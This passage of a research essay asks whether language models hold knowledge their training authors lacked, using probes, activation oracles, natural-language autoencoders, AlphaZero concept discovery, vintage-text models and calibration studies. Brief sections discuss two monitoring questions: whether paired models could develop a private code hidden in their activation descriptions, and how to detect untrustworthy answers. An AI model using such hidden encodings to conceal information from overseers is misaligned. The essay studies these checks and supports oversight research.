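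CCS recovered 54 per cent in that test, but only 15 per cent when it also trained on the hard questions. This is disappointing because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can use questions nobody can label. However, when CCS failed, it rarely did so by copying the model's output.

Probes trained on labeled examples sometimes did copy the model's answer. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is always the one the model is about to give, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) stresses that such examples can't determine which of the two a probe has learned. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, probes on the middle layers usually reported the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Whether a probe reported the truth therefore depended on the choice of layer as well as the labels.

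These are the best results for reading activations, but they concern things people already know and errors that were deliberately trained in. The fine-tuning taught each network to give the right answers for Alice, and in most cases changed its weights only slightly. The network may compute the same answer for Bob and alter it only late in the computation. When Mallen and colleagues let the fine-tuning change all the weights, the best method recovered 69 per cent instead of 76 (leaving out the largest model). A model trained on the ships' logs has no equivalent of Alice to show that it can answer the lemon question correctly.

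Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right answers. A detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with about 0.95 accuracy. That would help with a model that sometimes switches to a different way of answering. It probably wouldn't flag the "no" about lemons, because the model predicts the log-keepers' mistakes the same way it predicts everything else they write.

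### Describing activations in words

A probe returns a number for a question someone has chosen. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words, which lets researchers ask open-ended questions and might reveal things nobody thought to ask about.

Much of this work follows LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes prompts that control the target model's behaviour, for instance by giving it a persona or goal, and also writes questions and answers about those prompts. The researchers record the target's activations on the prompts and fine-tune a second model to answer the questions from the activations. If the training examples are too few or too similar, the second model may memorise superficial matches between activations and answers.

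Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied tasks and found that they worked on material quite unlike their training data. In one demonstration, a model playing Taboo gives hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it. The activation oracle names both the secret word and the aim of the game from that model's activations.

The source of an oracle's answers is hard to determine. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text that produced an activation and then answering from that text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) built a method from these two steps, in which one model reconstructs text from the activation and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. This method beat oracles matched to the larger models under study, even when a small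 model did the reconstruction. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an oracle has read anything beyond the words in the prompt.

In the lemons example, an oracle might recover the question from the activations and then answer "no" based on what its own training taught it about what log-keepers say. A decoder trained on no text about ships would be a cleaner test, since a correct answer couldn't come from its own knowledge. That seems feasible, because *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a single decoder to describe the activations of several models.

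Another weakness is that researchers can train an oracle only on cases where they know what the activations contain, and have to hope that it generalizes to the rest. The oracle could learn to be either a direct translator or a human simulator, which is the same problem researchers faced with the original model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid most of these labels. They train two copies of the target model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both learn to minimise the expected value of

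‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. Before this, both copies practise on summaries of text written by another Claude model, since otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. In the trained versions, the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. But the descriptions contained many false details about the text the model was reading. Broad themes and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable.

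Anthropic's staff have used the method to learn something they didn't know. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation independently. However, the discovery concerned the model's own training rather than the outside world.

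A description of a network's activations as it reads a ship's log might mention the link between lemons and health. But that link is a small part of what the network represents, and it could easily fall within the 20 to 40 per cent of the variance that the descriptions miss.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The clearest evidence that people can learn something new from a network's internals comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that strong players didn't already have.

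AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took positions on which two late versions of the program disagreed, and compared the line of play that the search favoured with inferior lines. For each idea they looked for the simplest direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation along the favoured line and z⁻ the activation along an inferior one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) "Simplest" meant the smallest sum of absolute values in v, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero.

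Most of the directions they found were useless or familiar, so they filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated an idea, then checked whether it chose the stronger program's moves in other, similar positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games didn't account for them better than human games did. That comparison is a rough test of novelty, since grandmasters may know an idea that doesn't appear in a sample of their games.

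Finally, four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. With 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, each player solved between one and five more than before. All four went through the same stages, so the study can't separate the effect of learning the ideas from that of practice or easier final puzzles. Answers were also marked correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

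The players' comments add some support. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, which provokes a small pawn advance, and then retreats the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster agreed that the detour was clever because the advanced pawn becomes a target. In one line, the pawn's advance makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

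A network can contain useful knowledge that experts lack, and experts can apparently learn some of it. But AlphaZero was never rewarded for predicting what a person would write or play, so it has no human answer competing with the better move. The researchers could also use its search to tell good lines of play from bad without asking anyone. They chose chess partly because moves are much easier to check than claims at the frontiers of science or medicine, where confirming a new idea may take an experiment.

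The nearest equivalent for the ships would use the logs instead of the questionnaire. Researchers could compare the model's activations on voyages where it predicts good health with those on voyages where it predicts sickness, and look for what in the ships' stores accounts for the difference. If lemons stood out, they could count the sick crews in the logs to check whether the model was right.

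## Do predictors track facts that their authors lacked?

Prompting, fine-tuning and probing can bring out only information that a model already has. If a network never linked lemons to health, none of these methods will produce the right answer. Their usefulness on such questions therefore depends on how often training on human text leaves a model with information that the text's authors didn't have.

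### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky imagines a web page on which every line gives a number and then the two primes that multiply to make it. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A predictor sees the product first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes with 100 digits, so a predictor that could factor products of such primes would have over 300 bits less loss per line than one that guessed. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage this. The example shows that the ability needed to predict a text perfectly can far exceed the ability needed to write it.

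Readers on the forum mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but they disputed Yudkowsky's conclusion that the task is harder than being a human. One replied that difficulty depends on the score required as well as the task. This reader argued that being human is also an open-ended task, because people predict what their eyes will see next and nobody does it perfectly. Another objected that the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of the loss that a particular network will reach.

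A network is far more likely to learn the link between lemons and health than to learn factoring, even though factoring would improve its predictions by over 300 bits per line and the lemon link by only 0.21 bits per ship. The network has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, and no small adjustment to its weights gets it part of the way to factoring large numbers, whereas a small adjustment can get it part of the way to expecting less sickness on ships with lemons.

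Training favours tracking a fact only as far as doing so improves predictions of text. To predict the ships' logs, it is enough for a network to represent that some foods go with healthy crews. Also representing the molecule responsible would not improve its predictions, unless the molecule explained something else in the logs, such as why boiled juice works less well.

In an experiment with simulated planets, a model stopped short in this way. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, reported that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it came up with a different wrong law for each system, so someone who probed the network for the law of gravity would not find it.

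### Details that writers leave out

The evidence is strongest for unstated facts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments from 520 Reddit accounts and asked for the writers' personal details, such as age, income and home town. One person had complained about getting stuck waiting for a hook turn on the way to work, and GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

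GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 per cent of the time. It needed only a prompt, without fine-tuning or search tools. However, the reference answers came from human labellers, who could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from. The score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers and can't show that the model notices more than they do. The gender test on blog posts is better evidence that a model can notice more than human readers, because the bloggers had stated their own gender and a lightly tuned model clearly beat the hired annotators.

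In both cases, the researchers asked about a text instead of having the model continue it. This avoids much of the conflict between the truth and the human-author answer. A model's best prediction for the next entry in the captain's log is still "all well". But if the log appears inside an inspector's report on whether the crew was sick, the model has to predict what the inspector would write, and the inspector has no reason to hide the outbreak and may well infer it from the short watches.

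### Averaging out individual errors

The simplest way for a predictor to beat its authors is to combine their estimates. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, illustrates this with Francis Galton's account of a 1906 competition to guess an ox's weight. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Some guesses were too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancelled out.

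A reader of the post pointed out that this works for noise and not for bias. If everybody's answer contains the same error b, plus a random error with variance σ², the expected squared error of an average of n answers is

b² + σ²/n.

Suppose log-keepers estimate how far their ship has sailed, and every estimate has the same 10-mile error plus a random error of around 40 miles. A single estimate is typically off by about 41 miles and the average of 100 estimates by about 11, but averaging more estimates won't reduce the typical error below 10 miles.

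Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists averaging as one of five ways in which an imitator could do better than the people it imitates. Specialization is another. People mostly write about what they know, so a model that gives the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs (and, less usefully, like an astrologer on star signs). The remaining three could in principle take a model beyond what any of its authors knew:

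- Interpolation combines what different people know. If one person knows the elevation of the land in the east and another knows it in the west, a model may estimate the middle better than either.
- Better priors, meaning better starting assumptions about which patterns are likely, could let a model find a cycle in astronomical records that the observers had missed.
- Tacit knowledge is what people use in their judgments but can't put into words. A model that predicts those judgments well must contain some of it.

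Cunningham also separates several meanings of "superhuman". A model might have a smaller average error than a typical person, than the average of everybody's answers, or than the best single person. The most demanding standard compares the model on each question with the person whose answer is closest to the truth. Cunningham thinks that noise reduction and specialization can easily meet the lower standards, but that the highest requires one of the last three mechanisms. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people through better priors, and had not found a clear-cut question that a model could answer but no human could.

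Chess provides a clean test of averaging because a chess engine can measure how well a model plays. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models only to predict moves in online games between players rated below some limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached ratings of around 1500, but with a limit of 1500 they didn't play better than the players they learned from.

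The gain came from how Zhang and colleagues sampled the moves. A model can sharpen its probabilities with a temperature T, which replaces each probability pᵢ by

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose 40 per cent of weak players find the good move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six blunders. At T = 1 the model plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, as they do. At T = 0.5 it plays it 73 per cent of the time, and at T = 0.1 almost always. No single player chose this well throughout a game, but the good move was the most popular one in most positions.

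The same procedure makes things worse for the questionnaire about lemons. At T = 0.5 the probability of "yes" drops from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, because the log-keepers' errors are all in the same direction. The chess result shows that a model can play better than anybody in its training data using only ideas already in that data. A model can outperform its authors this way, but the procedure doesn't help with a fact that most of them got wrong.

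### Connecting scattered documents

To show that a model can work out a fact that none of its authors knew, an experimenter needs a fact that appears in no document but follows from many. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) constructed several in *Connecting the Dots*. In one task, they gave a real city a meaningless name, such as City 50337, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements that each gave its distance from one other city.

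The distance from one known city places the unknown city on a circle. A second distance leaves at most two points, and a third usually leaves only one. Paris, for example, is 344 kilometres from London, 878 from Berlin and 1,053 from Madrid, and no other large city fits all three. After fine-tuning, the models could often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country or its food, without writing out intermediate reasoning or seeing the distances again in the prompt.

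Other tasks had the same structure. A model that had seen only the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and one that had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function and use its inverse. GPT-4 was more reliable than GPT-3.5, but both often failed on complicated functions. Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally worked better than putting the same examples in the prompt. They had no human baseline, but people with the whole list of distances and a map could easily find the city.

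Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to facts about the model itself in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned a model on choices between gambles in which it always took the riskier option. When they then asked it to describe its attitude, the model described itself as bold and inclined to take risks, although the training examples never described it that way.

These are the published experiments closest to the lemon case, and they show that a network can combine facts from separate documents and state the conclusion in words. The loss argument shows only that good predictors use such facts. The lemon case is harder for three reasons. First, the examples in these experiments were about little besides the fact to be inferred, whereas the ships' logs are a small part of a large corpus. Second, the models had already been trained to answer questions as assistants, which is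 some reason to expect them to give their own conclusions. Third, nobody had an opinion about City 50337, whereas 90 per cent of the log-keepers wrote that lemons don't help.

A small change to the experiment would isolate the effect of opinion. Researchers could replace "lemons" in the logs with a made-up word, train one model on those logs and another on the originals, and ask both whether the cargo keeps crews healthy. If only the first model's answer was "yes", then the model could make the inference and the log-keepers' opinion was hiding it. If both answers were "no", the model probably couldn't make the inference.

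### Results and events still to come

To test a model on unknown facts, researchers ask about results published, or events that happened, after its training data ends.

Yudkowsky proposed an extreme version in the discussion of *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*. He suggested training a model on dated scientific papers up to 2010, then having it write a paper from a title and a date in 2020. A reader objected that earlier papers don't determine later ones, because no amount of reasoning about the literature of 2010 would produce the properties of a bacterium discovered in 2018. Another replied that Darwin saw an orchid with a very deep flower and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long tongue must exist. Both are right about their own examples. A predictor gains from correctly inferring whatever it can, even if it can't infer the rest. The model might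 still write a paper that someone could have made up in 2010, as the objector suspected it would.

Experimenters have tried a much easier version of this, in which the model only has to choose between two results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and had specialists write a second version of each with a different but plausible result. They counted the version that was more probable under the model as its choice, without asking it a question. The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for 171 neuroscientists who saw the same pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. Base models did better than versions of the same models tuned for chat.

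This is impressive evidence that predictors pick up patterns in a scientific literature that experts miss. A chat-style question might well have revealed less, since comparing probabilities doesn't depend on whose answer the model would give. But the scientists who wrote the abstracts already knew their results when they wrote the background and described the methods. They may have hinted at the results, in which case the models were partly inferring something the writers knew but hadn't stated. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, which fits this explanation but also fits the possibility that they combined the methods with knowledge of the field. Neuroscientists given the same hints predicted the results less accurately than the models did.

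In the ship example, the abstracts correspond to the logs rather than the questionnaires. The likely author of a results section reports what happened, so the true answer is also the one a human author would give. Cunningham draws a similar distinction between two prompts about Venus. One is a question about where the planet will be on 16 June, and the other is the start of a report of where observers saw it that day. A model that had found a pattern unknown to astronomers should answer the question as an astronomer would, but complete the report with the planet's actual position. The neuroscience test, BrainBench, uses only the second kind of prompt, so we can learn from its results what models track, but very little about what they would say when asked.

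Models needed more help to predict results in AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of competing research ideas and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. All the test pairs came from papers published after the base model's training data ended. OpenAI's o3, without further training, did no better than chance. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on about 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for looking up papers, got 77 per cent right. On a smaller set of ideas in language processing, it scored 64 per cent, while human experts scored 49 per cent, which is about chance.

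The fine-tuning examples couldn't have included the test results, but they may have taught the model general rules about which kinds of ideas tend to work, so it is hard to say how much of the 77 per cent the model already had before fine-tuning. It seems clear that the experts couldn't have provided the right labels for these pairs, so they had to come from experiments.

Forecasting gives the least direct evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions that Metaculus asked between May and August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. Roughly a year earlier, they had led by about 20 points. Such systems usually search the news and often combine several runs of a model. Their success shows that AI can roughly match the best people at estimating what nobody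 yet knows. Like the mathematical proofs of 2026, it does not show that the base model already held the answers.

### Models trained only on old text

A modern model's training data covers the discoveries of the last century, so testing the model can't show whether it would have anticipated them. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. The cleaner approach is to train a new model only on old text and test it on what came next.

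Several such models now exist. Levine and colleagues released Talkie in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Two months later, *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presented TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens that ends in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists earlier projects, including Ranke-4B, which has versions with various cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has one version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

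Their makers measure foresight mainly through surprise. They feed the model a short description of a historical event and calculate

bits per byte = (total loss in bits) / (length of the text in bytes).

Dividing surprisal by the number of bytes lets us compare models that split text into different tokens. Levine and colleagues did this for nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after its cutoff date, most steeply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia, dated 1700 to 2025, and found a similar rise in TypewriterLM and other models of old text. A modern Llama model's surprisal stayed flat or fell slightly for recent events.

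The gradual rise in surprise may have more mundane causes than a limit of a decade or two on the model's foresight. Luo and colleagues scored the year together with the description, and a model trained on text that rarely mentions a date such as 1964 will give its digits a low probability. If the date adds ten bits to the total for a 100-byte text, that alone raises the score by 0.1 bits per byte. New words have the same effect, since a model trained on text up to 1913 will give "television" a low probability even in a sentence about something it might have foreseen. Surprise also began rising slightly before the cutoff dates, probably because a corpus ending in 1913 contains a century of writing about 1810 and only a few years of writing about 1910.

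*Lüshi-1840* (2026) supports this caution. It describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Its makers compared the model's surprise with a modern model's, year by year, on histories that scholars compiled after that date. For other models of older text, surprise relative to the modern model also rose in the later years, by 9 to 20 per cent, whether or not their training text ended in 1840. One of them had even been trained on a collection that included the test work. A rise in surprise may therefore show only that a model was trained mostly on older writing.

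A better test would use pairs, as BrainBench does. Researchers could write one true and one false description of the same later event, using words found in the model's training data, and compare the probabilities the model assigns them. The unfamiliar style and date would then affect both equally.

Luo and colleagues asked the models about events directly. Each question described an event and asked for its year and an explanation. One of Google's Gemini models marked the answers by two standards. The relaxed standard required correct details beyond those in the question, and the strict one also required the right year.

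| Model | Text ends | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 1,000 examples | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 288,000 examples | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
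| GPT-1900, tuned | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column is close to zero for every model, so none of them had much information about the future, from foresight or any other source. The rest of the table illustrates elicitation. Tuning multiplied Talkie's strict score by about twelve, though some of that gain might reflect new information, because the tuning used modern Claude models as judges and conversation partners. TypewriterLM's tuning could add little new information, because its makers accepted a response only if its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from a passage written before 1914. A thousand such examples still more than tripled its relaxed score, and using 288 times as many didn't raise it further. The base model evidently had a fair amount of information about history that it didn't produce when prompted, but somebody had already written all of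 it down.

Leaks spoil many of the more exciting results. When asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt. An astute observer might have guessed that in 1930, when Roosevelt was the newly re-elected governor of New York. But Talkie also named the Agricultural Adjustment Act and gave a slightly wrong date for it, and no one in 1930 could have known of the Act. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to filter out later text, but some still got through. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany had also leaked into the 13-billion-parameter model. These leaks may help explain why the model's surprise rose most steeply only in the 1950s, since leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s would have made those decades less surprising.

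Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, its knowledge of the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of journals founded before 1914. These volumes had passed the filter because library records often date a journal by the year it began. Modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps in old books cause similar leaks. Newer software for turning scanned pages into text is more accurate than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. The older software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only about 30 per cent as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions, or about 70 per cent after some automatic cleaning.

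Leakage makes foresight hard to identify, because a leak would also produce correct and detailed statements about the future, so more impressive answers are more suspicious. Researchers can reduce the problem by searching the corpus for the answer, as Luo and colleagues did, but that works only if they can recognise every form the answer might take.

The most ambitious attempt at rediscovery has this problem too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it would arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model. According to 张, Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and supplied the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein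 to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books without connecting the observations.

Even the one promising answer is hard to interpret. Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the model could have drawn on an old idea that resembled the new one. It may also have seen the new one in training. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's description of a stricter version, notes that the standard base model's training data included some text from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes another version that had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had introduced energy quanta in 1900, so those texts could have discussed them. The stricter version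 avoids both problems, but its training ends with reinforcement learning aimed at discoveries, and whoever designs the rewards knows what physicists later discovered.

Some researchers think that no model of this kind could have succeeded. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides discovery into induction (finding general rules in many observations), deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and abduction (inventing an explanation). In Zahavy's view, language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but their structure prevents abduction. The main example is general relativity, because Einstein had very few observations that the existing theory couldn't explain, and so had little basis for induction.

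Zahavy's example supports a narrower conclusion. If the data of 1911 hardly favoured general relativity over its rivals, then training a network to predict the text of 1911 would have done little to make it represent the theory, and neither prompting nor probing would find it. Whether a model could work out the theory by reasoning at length is a separate question, and the mathematical results of 2026 make a structural barrier look less likely. Mullainathan doubts that current models can infer general laws from sparse data, but he described an AI's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős as real conceptual progress that introduced some small new abstractions.

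Talkie could go modestly beyond its corpus when the prompt provided the material. Levine and colleagues gave it a few short programs in Python, a language created sixty years after its training cutoff, and asked it to write more. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example, and a model of the same design trained on web text did far better. Still, no author in the corpus could have supplied the decoder, and performance improved slowly with model size.

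These models are small, which limits what we can conclude from their failures. Talkie gets barely half of the earlier events right even after tuning and under the relaxed standard, so we would hardly expect it to infer later ones. A fairer test would use a fact that the corpus strongly supports but its authors mostly denied, such as one from the real history of scurvy. Around 1900, several medical authorities blamed the disease on tainted meat, while the journals of ships and polar expeditions recorded that crews stayed healthy on fresh meat and fell ill on preserved rations and weak lime juice. Researchers could have a model trained on text up to 1900 continue such journals with different foods in the stores, count the cases of scurvy it predicts, and then ask it what causes the disease.

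## Do calibrated answers express the model's own beliefs?

A network can use a fact in its predictions and still answer questions as somebody else would. But base models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that when they give answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of those answers are right. This suggests that their answers often express their own beliefs.

Calibration alone doesn't require knowledge. A program that gave 25 per cent to every option in a four-way multiple-choice test would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration is more interesting when a model's confidence varies a lot between questions and still matches its success rate. No author supplied those confidence levels. People who write down the capital of Burkina Faso mostly get it right, so if a model assigns the right city a probability of only 40 per cent, the uncertainty comes from the model's own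 patchy learning. This makes the 40 per cent look like a degree of belief.

### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the options had letters and the model only had to pick one. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

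Kadavath and colleagues then fine-tuned models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly. To check whether these models were only judging how hard a question is for anybody, they compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. On questions that only A got right, A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46 per cent and B's was 41. On questions that only B got right, B's was 48 and A's was 41. The gaps are small, but they could not have come from any human author, because nobody had written about which questions these two models could answer.

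Those tests mostly concerned single tokens, such as the letter of an option. In open-ended answers, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but divide the probability between them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. It covered over 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

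Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. It could lower its loss by making a simple change whenever its confidence is 70 per cent, namely multiplying the odds of its favourite answer by a constant:

0.7/0.3 × 0.643 ≈ 0.6/0.4.

This would reduce the loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds every such adjustment that reduces the loss and is easy to learn.

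The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they usually couldn't predict their final answers in advance, and their calibration broke down. They became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but its share of the 50 attempts was much lower than its accuracy. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict each model's final answers directly from the question. Calibration was better in the cases where this was easy for the add-on.

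The explanation covers only training that minimises log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues had found that an assistant trained on human ratings was badly overconfident. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also found that tuning hurt calibration, even where accuracy improved. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also trained on preferences between responses, was much worse.

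Several things may contribute to this loss. Most benchmarks give no marks for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than an honest refusal. The chat format may also play a part. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the tuning. Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

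The loss isn't universal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested, by all three of its methods. Where calibration does suffer, it is often repairable. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed their assistant by raising the temperature to 2.5, which turns a confidence of 99 per cent on a yes-or-no question into 86. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model's confidence to correct tuned models without any labeled answers. In one case this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 percentage points to 5. Such repairs suggest that tuning often exaggerates a model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. (A KL penalty, which keeps a tuned model's probabilities close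 to the base model's, is a way to limit the damage in advance.)

None of these repairs would correct the answer about lemons. If tuning raised the base model's probability for "no" from 0.9 to 0.996, a temperature of 2.5 would bring it back to 0.9, and the model would still favor the wrong answer.

### What the probabilities are about

Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem compares a model's answers with completions drawn from a source of text. For the training text, those completions are whatever its authors wrote. A base model's uncertainty may well be its own, in that it reflects what the network has learned, but it is uncertainty about what text comes next.

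On the lemon questionnaire, the probability of 0.9 for "no" is therefore a perfectly calibrated prediction of the log-keepers' answers, but it is wrong about lemons. Comparing the model's answers with the truth wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose the questionnaire has 100 questions, and 90 per cent of the log-keepers agree on each one. A model that always gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.9 is calibrated about the log-keepers. If the majority is right on 90 of the questions, the model is also calibrated about the truth, and the lemon question is one of the ten the majority gets wrong.

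Trivia and school mathematics questions can't separate the two readings, because the people who wrote the answer keys knew the answers, so a good prediction of the key is also a good estimate of the truth. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'".

Calibration should be harder on questions about popular misconceptions, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA for this reason. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on that benchmark when the answer options had letters. A likely explanation is that lettered options make the text look like an exam, and people who write exam answer keys usually know, for example, that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck. The model would still be predicting what an author would write,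 but that author would be better informed.

A test that separates the two readings needs questions on which the authors were wrong and a base model whose training text ends before anyone corrected them, as in the tests on scurvy and newly settled conjectures. Checking whether the model repeats old errors wouldn't be enough. Even if an ideal judge gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 claims, about ten of those claims will be false, and anyone who later examines only those ten will find the judge confidently wrong every time.

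A fairer test would compare claims that later turned out false with claims that held up, matched for how widely people accepted them at the time. In the ship example, the test could pair the claim that lemons are useless with a true claim that 90 per cent of log-keepers also accept. If the model's probabilities only predict what authors would write, it should give both groups about the same probability. If the evidence in the logs also affects the probabilities, it should give the false claims a lower one.

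Such a model is hard to build because later text leaks into its training data, and undated books add to the problem. *Lüshi-1840* first dated its Chinese books by the earliest dynasty name in the opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The re-dated and cleaned corpus still had 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

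### Admitting ignorance in words

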